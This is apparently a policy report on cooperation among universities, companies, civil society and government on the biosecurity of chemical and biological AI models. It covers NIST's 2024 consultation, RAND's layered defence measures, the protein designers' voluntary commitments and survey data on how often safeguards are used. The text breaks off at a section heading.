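# Cooperation between academia, industry, civil society and government on the safety of chemical and biological AI models

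## What chem-bio AI models are and what each sector can do about them

Chemical and biological AI models, or chem-bio AI models, can help analyse, predict or generate chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. A sequence is the order of the letters in DNA or RNA, or of the amino acids in a protein. A structure is a molecule's shape, and a function is what the molecule does. This definition of chem-bio AI models comes from *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for public comment that NIST, the US standards agency, issued through its AI Safety Institute (since 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI). The request's examples include protein design tools, programs that assemble genomes and laboratory platforms that run experiments by themselves. Such models can speed up the search for drugs and vaccines, mostly because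 good predictions save laboratory time. They could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen or toxin. Universities, companies, civil society and governments need to work together to prevent that, because each has only some of the means to do so.

### Specialised models and general-purpose models

The definition covers two rather different kinds of system. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data and returns sequences, structures or scores. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of British AI regulation, gives the example of AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs that predicts the shapes of biological molecules and how they interact. A biologist studying where a drug might attach to a protein can start from such a prediction and skip months of laboratory work. Chemical models do similar work on small molecules. A chemist might use one to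 rank a thousand candidate painkillers and then make only the top ten.

A general-purpose model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, learns from text on many subjects and answers in ordinary language. A student can ask it why enzymes stop working at high temperatures. It counts as a chem-bio model only because chemistry and biology are among the subjects it can discuss.

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but this safeguard doesn't work on protein or genome models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that these models take in a sequence and have no representation of what the user means to do with the result. Safety therefore has to come from outside the model, through the choice of training data, control over who may use the model, and checks on its outputs. Rules written for chatbots fit these models poorly,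 as Zakaria (2026) also argues in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe. Export controls on advanced chips are one of the few ways governments can influence the largest AI developers, but they may not affect the many specialised models that need only modest computing power and open datasets.

The two kinds are also getting harder to tell apart. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit body in which large AI companies work on safety, deals with agents. These are general-purpose models that can plan, remember and operate other software, including specialised biological tools. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in making a drug. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding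 against AI bioweapons*, Anthropic does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model. A user who could never have run a protein-design program may soon be able to ask an agent to run it, and the agent's developer may then be the only party able to notice.

### The terms of the debate

Biology is a *dual-use* field, meaning that the same knowledge and tools can be used for good or harm. In a RAND (2026) podcast, Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads the work on AI and biology at RAND, an American non-profit research institute, described three kinds of risk. AI might lower the barriers to getting a biological weapon, help someone evade the controls on materials, or produce designs that do not exist in nature.

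Her first group concerns *uplift*, which is how much better a person performs a task with AI help than without it. A chatbot that recites a textbook therefore gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. In the evidence that Chan and colleagues review, uplift has so far been larger for work on a computer than for work in the laboratory.

An *information hazard* is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, uses the term for research findings that have scientific value but could do significant damage in the wrong hands. Information hazards are a constant problem for cooperation on safety, because a careful demonstration that a model is dangerous may itself be dangerous to publish, so somebody has to decide who may read it.

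*Managed access* means giving a model or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, with stricter checks for riskier items. The framework of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, has three parts: a way to grade risk, tiers of access to match, and practices for verifying that users are legitimate. *Synthesis screening* happens later, when a design is about to be made into a physical molecule. Laboratories commonly order DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier that screens checks both the sequence and the customer. Screening can catch a dangerous design whatever software produced it, provided it recognises the danger.

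### How many tools there are

Chan and colleagues report that the field has 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Their figure comes from the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, a 2025 study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. Zakaria's slides on the same study give a total of 1,131 unique tools: 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. The slides include no explanation for the difference of 24. It hardly affects the argument, but both totals are in circulation.

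The researchers narrowed the full list to 367 tools that might be at the frontier of the field, then chose 57 of them for close assessment. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 "Red", the category of high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 61.5% of the high-concern tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. It also cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

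Chan and colleagues found no correlation across 57 tools between how much a tool could contribute to misuse and how easy it was to obtain. If developers had been weighing the danger before releasing their tools, the riskier ones should have been harder to get. Some developers evidently do weigh it. Google DeepMind, for example, restricts AlphaProteo, a protein-design model, to selected researchers.

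The count is probably too low by now, because almost as many tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. It also covers mainly biology. Of the study's eight categories, which include protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties, only the design of small biomolecules reaches far into chemistry.

The index is itself a small example of an information hazard. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that it does not disclose which 57 tools the researchers assessed. A public list of the 13 highest-risk tools would help funders and universities, but it would also help anyone who wanted to misuse them. RAND plans to keep the assessments up to date in an online observatory that would also restrict detailed information, giving summaries to the public and full assessments to trusted government users.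 The observatory would include a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own models.

### What each sector holds

**Companies** that run general-purpose models hold the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. As long as a company keeps its weights private and serves the model from its own computers, it can refuse requests, suspend accounts and read logs of what users asked. It also has computing power that few universities can match. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra describes tests of several open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. Their capabilities were close to those of the leading closed models, and removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. A company's control over its own model therefore does little to reduce the risk from a rival's open-weight model.

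**Universities** and research institutes build much of the specialised field. Guerra told Axios that drug and biotechnology companies tend to keep their tools and data proprietary, which already limits access, and that she worries more about open tools and data, including those from academia. She was not criticising biologists, who share because their field exists to make discoveries and save lives. Universities also have people who have done the experiments. Much laboratory skill is learned by doing and hard to write down, and it takes someone with that skill to judge whether a model's plausible instructions would work. Academic groups generally cannot see who uses their models or how. Once a group has posted a model's weights for download, it has no usage logs to check and cannot block a user by closing an account.

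**Governments** have classified knowledge of who has tried to make chemical and biological weapons and how far they got. Without it, outside testers may spend weeks on a question that an intelligence analyst knows is harmless, or miss one that matters. Governments can also make safety measures mandatory. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes that the US government require biosecurity tests before high-risk AI systems are released, incident reports afterwards, and screening of DNA orders. It also proposes incentives that only a state can offer, such as protection from liability and preference in public purchasing. Chan and colleagues find no binding system for verifying either DNA synthesis or access to models. The European Union already requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk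 to evaluate them and report incidents, though openly released models are partially exempt.

**Civil society**, which here means think tanks, foundations and other non-profit bodies, can contribute mainly by bringing together people who would not otherwise meet and by saying in public what a company or an agency would rather not, though it has no models to withhold or laws to enforce. In 2026 RAND and the organisation Helena held two workshops on AI-enabled biological threats. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* records that at the second, in May, 15 specialists in biosecurity, AI and foreign policy were asked to turn ideas from the first into plans that specified the resources and the responsible parties. CLTR's *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, offered practical criticism to a single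 government about specialised tools, at a time when most official attention was on chatbots. Foundations can also pay for work that no one else's budget covers.

The sectors are less separate in practice. Guerra, now at RAND, was the contact person for the 2024 request for comments and built up the US government's capacity to test AI models before she left. Expertise often moves between sectors when someone changes jobs, but relying on that alone is risky.

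### Nine measures and who controls them

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which RAND (2026) published on 18 August, is the clearest recent attempt to fit these pieces together. Guerra and her colleagues considered different kinds of attacker, from a lone individual to a state programme, and looked for points on each one's path from idea to weapon where an obstacle would slow them down. They focused on the worst case, an event at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, and arrived at nine measures in four groups. The table lists the parties that control each group, broadly following the division of responsibilities that Chan and colleagues propose.

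| Purpose | Measures | Who controls them | What those parties cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict information | Three, among them safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive ones | Companies and academic developers; cloud providers | Recall a model after open release, or restrain another developer |
| Restrict materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | DNA suppliers and makers of DNA-synthesis machines | See what a customer has asked an AI model, or bind a competitor that does not screen |
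| Detect misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of model use, and sharing of warning signs | Companies for the monitoring; companies and governments together for the sharing | See activity on a rival's service or on a private computer |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Public-health, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies | Stop an attacker who does not fear being caught |

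Which sector matters most depends on the attacker. Someone with little money or training may give up if a model refuses to help and a supplier refuses to sell. Refusals achieve little against a state programme, which has its own scientists and can make its own DNA, so a policy that consists only of company safeguards works mainly against amateurs. For state programmes, RAND relies instead on the fear of being identified and the prospect that a fast medical response would limit the harm from an attack.

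The case for cooperation is strongest in the detection group. Suppose someone puts odd questions to two AI services, sends partial orders to three DNA suppliers and buys equipment from another firm. Each company sees one customer doing something slightly unusual, as legitimate researchers do every day. Only a body that sees all of this activity could recognise a pattern. RAND concludes that no single entity can provide the infrastructure for this, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Better filters at any one firm would not help much. Firms need a channel for sharing information, but customers' privacy and commercial secrecy are obstacles to building one.

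RAND judges that the nine measures together could meaningfully reduce the risk, but this is based on analysis, and nobody has tried the system in practice. Some of the measures would take years to build, and several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone, which is a serious limitation because the field's tools come from 76 countries. The measures could also hinder science. Guerra proposes putting only the most sensitive data behind tiers of access, which would leave most biologists unaffected, but the outcome would depend on who decides which data to restrict and how quickly legitimate researchers get access. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also raises the possibility that capable tools will spread anyway, in which case money might be better spent on helping society cope with wide access than on trying to prevent it. RAND partly accepts this point by including three deterrence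 measures.

### Four forms of cooperation

The sectors have worked together in four main ways, and in each, one party provides something another lacks.

Through *consultation and convening*, the people who will write a rule or voluntary standard hear the knowledge and opinions of those it would affect. A government may ask for comments, or a non-profit may bring scientists and officials together. This is the cheapest form of cooperation and the easiest to start, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act afterwards.

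In *shared testing*, outsiders examine a model that a company or laboratory has built. Government scientists may test it before its release, or academic experts may take part in red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour. The developer must give the testers some access, and the testers must usually accept limits on what they publish.

*Information sharing* means passing on warnings about, for example, a newly found weakness, a suspicious customer, or a threat that an intelligence agency has noticed. It is the most direct way to deal with the problem of scattered signals. It also requires the most trust, because the information can embarrass whoever shares it and could be hazardous if it leaked.

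*Joint funding* pays for things that all parties want but none would pay for alone, such as a large laboratory trial or a screening tool that every supplier can use. Parties may make part of their contribution in kind, by providing computing, model credits, access or staff time instead of money. A company that supplies the models for a study of its own products saves the researchers a lot of money, but it also gains a stake in the results.

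## The US government's 2024 request for advice on chem-bio models

On 4 October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute asked the public for advice on the safety of chem-bio models. The request contained 23 questions and closed on 3 December. Most of the questions were technical. The institute asked how to measure and reduce a model's potential for misuse, what new risks arise when several models work together, and whether AI strengthens or weakens existing defences such as synthesis screening. The last group of questions was about organisation. The institute asked how academia, industry, civil society and government should cooperate on the safety of these models (question 5b), how the people who build and use them already cooperate (5c), and what national AI safety institutes could add (5e and 5f).

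Anyone could reply through the federal government's comments website. NIST ran the consultation and offered no payment for responses, which suits organisations that already employ people to write policy papers. One reply is 32 pages long, and a small university group that has just released a protein model is unlikely to produce anything similar. NIST promised only to consider every relevant comment that arrived on time, and wrote that responses "may inform" the institute's approach to biosecurity tests and safeguards.

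### Who replied, and on whose behalf

*Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) is a 32-page submission from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The centre has worked on biosecurity for 25 years, and its main concern is pandemics. It also had a professional interest in the outcome, since the forum it proposed would need biosecurity experts like its own.

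The Frontier Model Forum represented the makers of general-purpose models, and its members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) begins with the caveat that the Forum doesn't work on specialised models, and deals mainly with what happens when a chatbot or agent operates one. The Forum's members would probably have been the first developers to face any new tests.

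The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (2024), or EBRC, is a non-profit public-private partnership whose members include prominent American scientists and engineers. They stand to gain from better biological tools, and many depend on the free exchange of data. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, had no models or data of its own to protect. CAIP's *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) recommends legal duties whose costs would fall on others.

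A fifth reply came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that studies technology and national security. *RFI Response* (Batalis and Venkatram, 2024) does not answer question 5, but it contradicts some other respondents on testing and data.

None of these five organisations develops specialised models, although EBRC's members may well include people who do. Chemistry also got little attention. NIST had asked about both chemical and biological models, but Johns Hopkins limited its recommendations to biological ones and the Forum wrote mostly about biological threats.

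### What they proposed

Three of the respondents answered the questions on cooperation directly.

| Respondent | How the sectors should cooperate (5b) | How they already did (5c) | What national institutes could add (5e and 5f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | A public-private forum, possibly with classified briefings | Very little, outside one task force | Policies on sharing model weights; a permanent international forum |
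| Frontier Model Forum | Research grants and meetings of experts | No answer | Norms for reporting test results without spreading hazards |
| EBRC | Workshops, leading to best practices and training | Research consortia set up by funders | Shared test sets and warnings; talks at scientific conferences |

The Johns Hopkins centre started from the gap between what AI companies and biosecurity specialists know. In November 2023 it had brought together 51 people from companies, government, universities and think tanks. The company participants said they were ready to help but wanted the government to tell them which risks to put first and how to judge whether their models posed those risks.

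The forum was meant to fill that gap. The institute would set it up with the Department of Energy, which had scientific expertise the institute lacked. Companies would put staff forward for security clearances so that officials could brief them on classified threats. Companies would also share information with officials, including red-teaming results. A similar centre already existed for biotechnology firms, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to host and pay for this one.

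The Frontier Model Forum said it was already supporting research with grants from the AI Safety Fund and holding meetings where experts from all four sectors share good practice. Both activities are useful, but neither commits a company to anything new, and the Forum did not ask the government to do anything in its answer to question 5b.

Under EBRC's plan, academics, companies and officials would meet to agree on the hazards, turn their conclusions into best practices, and teach these to laboratory heads and their trainees. Safety and ethics courses for science students would also cover the models. This plan would work more slowly and might take years to change how anyone builds a model, but it would reach university researchers, whom a forum for company staff with security clearances would largely miss.

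CAIP put more weight on obligation than on cooperation. It wanted the government to make evaluations of chem-bio models mandatory, require DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories (which run experiments for remote customers) to screen customers and orders, and consider licensing certain models. The institute could not have imposed any of this by itself, because its testing arrangements with companies were voluntary. Still, CAIP had a point, because the forums and workshops in the other proposals would do nothing about developers who stay away.

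In answer to question 5c, Johns Hopkins reported that only one group had tried to bring together developers of general-purpose and biological models to work on safety. That group was Task Force 4.2 of the consortium that the institute had assembled to advise it. Developers of biological models had been largely absent from the task force, and Johns Hopkins urged the institute to actively invite them.

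The centre blamed the split on habit. People tested large language models for biological risk but treated biological design tools, which were smaller, as a separate subject. Protein designers had made voluntary commitments, which NIST mentioned in its request, but how they would carry them out was still undecided.

EBRC was more optimistic and pointed to consortia on AI in biomedicine and biosecurity set up by funders such as the National Institutes of Health, but it gave no example of a consortium that had tested a model for dangerous capabilities. Johns Hopkins's account is more convincing because it named the task force and said who was missing from it.

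### Disputes over tests, data and thresholds

All five respondents thought that the methods for testing these models were immature. One reason is that different kinds of model take different inputs and return different outputs. A tester can put the same biology question to any chatbot, but a test written for a protein model may be useless for a genome model. Johns Hopkins proposed a standard suite of tests, offered by the government or a third party, so that each developer would not have to invent its own. EBRC suggested secure "sandboxes" in which outsiders could examine a model without exposing its owner's trade secrets. Both groups, and the Frontier Model Forum, also wanted tests of models working in combination, because tools that look harmless separately may be harmful when used together.

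Respondents disagreed about what a test could show. Batalis and Venkatram doubted the value of testing whether a model can produce something harmful. They gave the example of a model that makes proteins more stable. The physics of stability is the same for a medicine and a toxin, so any model that can stabilise the medicine can also stabilise the toxin. A model that fails to stabilise the toxin may simply be poor at stabilising proteins in general.

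Johns Hopkins began from the same overlap but concluded, more hopefully, that developers could reuse the performance tests they already run. It cited the protein model ESM3, whose developers compared a version trained without certain viral sequences with one trained on them. Leaving out the sequences made the model worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, without unduly reducing its performance on other proteins.

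This answers part of the Georgetown objection by showing that dangerous and useful abilities can sometimes be separated. It doesn't help with protein stability, where they are the same ability. Leaving data out is also not a lasting safeguard once a model is openly available, since EBRC reported that outsiders had undone it in one case within weeks.

Respondents disagreed more sharply about data. Johns Hopkins wanted agencies to prevent the release of "highly sensitive" biological data while still giving legitimate researchers access. Answering the same question, EBRC said that controls on publicly developed datasets were probably not feasible. Its reasons were that scientists collaborate across institutions and borders, that openness is one of their core values, and that anyone shut out of a dataset might produce a similar one.

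Batalis and Venkatram warned that restrictions would also make models worse. Toxicity data, for instance, help drug developers drop candidates with bad side effects, and a model trained without data on a class of dangerous molecules may fail to avoid it. They conceded that the government might define a small set of high-risk data, such as specific genetic elements from pathogens that it already regulates. The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears. The remaining question is whether researchers around the world would respect a short list, and EBRC's members are better placed to judge that than a think tank is.

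EBRC's account of AlphaFold 3 suggests academics might resist limits on access to models. Google DeepMind at first offered the model only through its own service and limited each user to 10 submissions a day. Many academics objected that this prevented proper peer review and went against open science. The company then released code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights.

The respondents also differed on which models deserve scrutiny. Johns Hopkins listed three triggers: a developer's claim that the model has a worrying capability, training on highly sensitive data, and training that uses more than 10²³ computing operations. The computing threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computing they have used, but a harmless model can exceed it. The centre acknowledged that the threshold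 also becomes outdated quickly.

The genome model Evo 2 appeared within three months of the consultation's close. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, published by the same centre, Melissa Hopkins puts the model's training at 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times the threshold. The government has since revoked the order.

EBRC preferred thresholds based on capabilities. Experts would decide which abilities are too dangerous to release without safeguards, and developers would test for those. This comes closer to measuring the danger than the computing threshold does. But a capability threshold has to be specific enough to test, and a specific public list of dangerous abilities could be an information hazard, whereas the computing threshold can be published safely.

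### The limits of replying in public

Respondents had no private way to submit evidence to any part of the consultation. NIST posted the comments "without change or redaction" and told respondents to leave out anything they did not want the public to see, such as confidential business information. It refused comments by post, fax or email. It also asked for copies of studies that were not widely available, but owners of unpublished evidence could submit it only if they were willing to make it public.

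Careful respondents would withhold the most useful information about risk. A company might know that its unreleased model had done alarmingly well on a test, a university group might have found a weakness that nobody could yet fix, and people with security clearances might know what a particular group had tried to make. None of them could put this on a public website, so the published replies contain much more about how to look for danger than about what anyone had found.

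Several respondents asked for more private ways to share information. EBRC warned that detailed test results could help people defeat a model's safeguards, and proposed controlled access to methods, test sets and results. Frontier Model Forum staff raised the problem of attention hazards, where publicity alerts people to a danger they might never have considered. Johns Hopkins designed its forum to handle sensitive information, including secrets.

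Openness still had advantages, because NIST did not have to know in advance who had something to say. In a closed meeting of invited experts, NIST would have heard more about particular dangers, but it could easily have missed the people who thought the dangers overstated or the remedies harmful. Publishing the responses also lets outsiders see what each group wanted, including that the companies' association offered no new duties for its members and that a biosecurity centre proposed a larger role for biosecurity experts.

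NIST's request did not provide for an independent review of how the institute used the replies. The replies are public, so anyone can at least compare them with what the government did next.

The lack of confidentiality mattered more for some questions than for others. People can discuss how to organise a forum, who should pay for it and whether testing should be compulsory without revealing anything dangerous, so a public consultation was a sensible way to ask question 5b. It was a poor way to ask about dangerous capabilities, because those questions needed a second, confidential round with some of the same people, which the request did not promise.

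### What the government did next

NIST does not appear to have published a summary of the replies or a formal response to them. Its notice of the consultation, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information Related to Responsible Development* (2024), which it last updated in February 2025, contains neither.

The institute was also revising its general guidance on the misuse of large AI models. EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI’s Draft Document* (March 2025) supports the new draft but asks the institute to better characterise the risks of specialised chemical and biological tools and to develop safeguards for them. Much of what it asks for had been the subject of the consultation on chem-bio models, which EBRC had also responded to and which had closed three months earlier.

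By then the institute's future was in doubt. When the new administration sought ideas for an AI Action Plan that March, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked for "AISI or its equivalent" to develop methods for biosecurity testing.

On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Two of the department's three examples of these risks were biosecurity and chemical weapons.

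Observers differed over how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. MacKenzie's reading fits the statement well on chem-bio testing, but less well on international matters. In answer to question 5e, EBRC had written that no single nation could bear responsibility for biological safety, and Johns Hopkins had hoped that the world's safety institutes would agree on common policies. But CAISI's new duties included protecting American technology from "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments.

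The Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. Melissa Hopkins lists and comments on the three tasks in its biosecurity section. Institutions that receive federal research money must use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government is to enforce this instead of relying on assurances. The White House science office is to bring government and industry together to design a way for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers. CAISI is to work with security agencies and research institutions to build and maintain national-security tests.

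Other parts of the plan also relate to the 2024 questions. CAISI is to work with developers to test the most advanced AI systems, and to hold meetings at least twice a year where federal agencies and researchers compare ways of testing AI.

Some of this resembles what the respondents had asked for, but it is hard to credit the consultation with it. The screening rule renews one from Biden's 2023 order, issued a year before the request. Melissa Hopkins counts several of the tasks among her centre's main recommendations, but she is referring to those it made separately for the Action Plan in 2025. The twice-yearly meetings come closest to the forum that Johns Hopkins had proposed, but they are narrower. They cover AI testing in general, and the plan does not list companies or civil society among those attending.

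On data and openness, the plan is closer to the positions of the Georgetown authors and EBRC. It calls for quality standards for biological training data and suggests sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land, partly to train future models. Melissa Hopkins wants exceptions or controlled access for organisms that could cause a pandemic. The plan also supports open-source AI, according to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a Georgetown database of AI policies. In 2024, Johns Hopkins had asked for guidance on when developers should withhold model weights.

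The law firm McDermott's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) describes these policy goals as nonbinding. In January 2026, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) held a hearing where a main question was how the White House science office was coordinating the work.

The plan gives specialised models, the subject of the original request, less prominence than general-purpose ones. CAISI's testing task covers "frontier" systems, and Melissa Hopkins notes that most of these are large language models. She argues that a very small number of biological models, such as Evo 2, pose comparable risks, and that CAISI should work out how to identify them and then offer their developers tests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

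## The voluntary commitments of protein-design researchers

By October 2024, more than a hundred scientists had adopted the voluntary commitments that NIST mentioned in its request. The commitments concern the use of AI in protein design, which creates new proteins to serve as vaccines, medicines or enzymes. Most signatories build or use the specialised models that NIST asked about.

### From a summit in Seattle to a public pledge

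The pledge began with a summit in Seattle on 25 October 2023, hosted by the Institute for Protein Design, part of the University of Washington's medical school. According to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, academics met representatives of companies, philanthropic bodies and government, including the White House science office. Specialists in cybersecurity, DNA synthesis and emergency response also came. The institute's later *Responsible AI in Protein Science* also lists ethicists and science publishers as attendees. The institute left the summit with a plan for voluntary guidelines.

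Ten people then drafted *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* (Carter, Curtis, Emerson and colleagues, 2024). Only two of them, Jeffrey Gray and Alexander Rives, are on the April 2025 list of signatories. Five others are on a separate list of supporters, including Andrew Hebbeler of CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, and Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. So people from outside the laboratories contributed substantially to what looks like scientists governing themselves. This probably improved the text, since biosecurity specialists know which commitments matter.

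The drafters published the statement on 8 March 2024 at a protein-modelling conference in Boston. Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported more than 90 signatories that day. A week later, Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develop protein-modelling software, reported a total of 154 in *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). That total appears to include supporters as well as signatories. By 24 April 2025, there were 186 signatories and almost 50 supporters.

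Most signatories work at universities, but nearly a quarter list a company as their employer, including Microsoft, Merck and Novo Nordisk. Three work at US national laboratories. The supporters include staff of IBBIS, NTI, RAND and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Between them, the two groups represent every sector in some way. GeekWire reported that no one from Google DeepMind was among the early signatories. A spokesperson pointed to Google's AI principles and to the consultation the company held before it released AlphaFold. Two DeepMind researchers had signed by April 2025.

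Researchers signed the commitments as individuals. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* explains that signing does not imply an institution's endorsement. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed, but Microsoft did not. A company usually has the final say over how it releases a model.

The list also has gaps. The signatories work in 23 countries, but the RAND Europe and CLTR index found tools in 76. Only six signatories work in China, which together with the United States produces most of the field's models. The institute invites senior researchers to sign, so students and junior scientists, who do much of the model building, are covered only if their supervisors pass the commitments on.

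Neither the statement nor the institute's accounts of the summit give a budget. Signing was free, and the pledge came with no funding to carry it out.

### The ten commitments and who could check them

Signatories agree to carry out the commitments "in ways that are appropriate for them", and the statement suggests some methods for each. It does not create a monitoring body, require reports or provide for sanctions for any of the ten commitments. The table shows what an outsider could find out without a monitoring body or required reports, and which part of the text comes closest to a check.

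| Commitment | Could an outsider check it? | Closest thing to a check in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do research that benefits society and avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Hardly. Published work is visible, but "overall harm" is a matter of judgement | None |
| 2. Support preparation for outbreaks and other emergencies | Partly, from published work, though almost any support counts | None |
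| 3. Buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | Yes, but only with access to private purchase records | A suggested list of suppliers, and screening as a condition of publication |
| 4. Support better screening of DNA orders | Partly, from published tools; security exercises may be confidential | None |
| 5. Evaluate one's own software and reduce meaningful risks | Only if the developer publishes the results | A suggestion to limit release when a risk cannot be resolved |
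| 6. Help improve the methods of evaluation | Partly, from published research | None |
| 7. Review capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | An outsider could learn that a meeting took place, but not what people said | The meetings themselves, with no named organiser or timetable |
| 8. Report concerning research practices | No. Reports are usually confidential, and silence may mean there was nothing to report | "Appropriate authorities", which the statement does not name |
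| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of research | Yes, by reading the paper or notes released with a model | A suggestion to disclose risks and safeguards when sharing software |
| 10. Revise the commitments and share them with newcomers | Revisions are visible; conversations with students are not | None |

The promise to communicate risks is the easiest to check, because readers can see whether a paper discusses them. The promise about buying DNA is the most concrete, but even purchase records would not establish whether researchers had kept it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* relies on suppliers' declarations about their own screening, which the centre does not verify.

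The promise to evaluate software matters most for the safety of the models themselves, but it leaves much to the developer's judgment. The statement makes openness the default and reserves limits on access for models with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". Developers therefore decide how hard to look for risks and which ones count as meaningful. A group that tests its model carelessly will identify fewer risks and have less reason to restrict it.

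The signatories began to work on some of this. Members of Rosetta Commons discussed related questions at a roundtable in August 2024 and a workshop in Copenhagen that November, and surveyed their colleagues. They used what they learned to answer NIST's request (Rosetta Commons, 2025), so the government heard from some builders of specialised models.

In January 2025, people from software development, biosecurity policy and related fields met at a further workshop in Washington to put the statement into practice. About 40 attended in person, according to Rosetta Commons' account of its biosecurity fellowship (2025). Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) names CEPI, Sentinel Bio and the Open Molecular Software Foundation as partners in advancing the commitments. Three gatherings in six months were a good start on the promise to meet regularly.

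The Washington workshop led to a list of recommended actions for scientists, policymakers and funders. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes making DNA screening robust to AI-designed sequences and weighing the risks and benefits of design tools. Five of the report's 12 authors had also drafted the original statement, which gave the work continuity but meant that the follow-up was not an independent review.

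### How many models have safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the often repeated figure that 3% of biological tools have any safeguards. This figure seems to come from *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), a report on a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models. The report covered more than 360 models and found that fewer than 3%, or about ten, had any safeguard. It counted filtering the training data, evaluating risks, refusing harmful requests and controlling access as safeguards.

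Villalobos and Atanasov gave priority in their survey to recent models that were especially capable, large or scientifically influential. They also found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. A survey that included more obscure models might therefore have found an even lower share with safeguards.

Epoch AI's newer survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, is a better test of the pledge because it covers models released since September 2024, at least six months after the statement appeared. Epoch AI searched academic databases, used language models to filter roughly 34,000 results, and identified 1,196 AI models, of which 3.2% had a documented safeguard. That figure overstates how often biologists add safeguards, because the sample includes the leading chatbots, 95% of which had them. Among the other models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models.

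The survey also recorded whether developers had checked for dangers before release, which is close to what the signatories had promised. Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% had a test for risky capabilities. Here too, more than half of the qualifying models were chatbots. The survey did not count papers that only acknowledged the risks or argued that the benefits outweighed them, and citing the community statement would not have been enough either.

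Epoch AI may have missed some safeguards. Its staff checked by hand every model that appeared to have one, but only the most notable of the others, and a developer might describe a safeguard somewhere other than in the paper. The 1.4% figure could therefore be too low, but Epoch AI is unlikely to have missed a widespread practice of testing models before release.

Signatories may have kept their word despite these low figures. Most of the developers in the survey had probably never signed, and many models may need no safeguard. For example, a program that predicts whether a protein will dissolve in water is unlikely to be useful as a weapon. The signatories promised to deal with meaningful risks, so a fair test of whether they did so has to consider how dangerous each tool is.

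### What the index of biological tools adds

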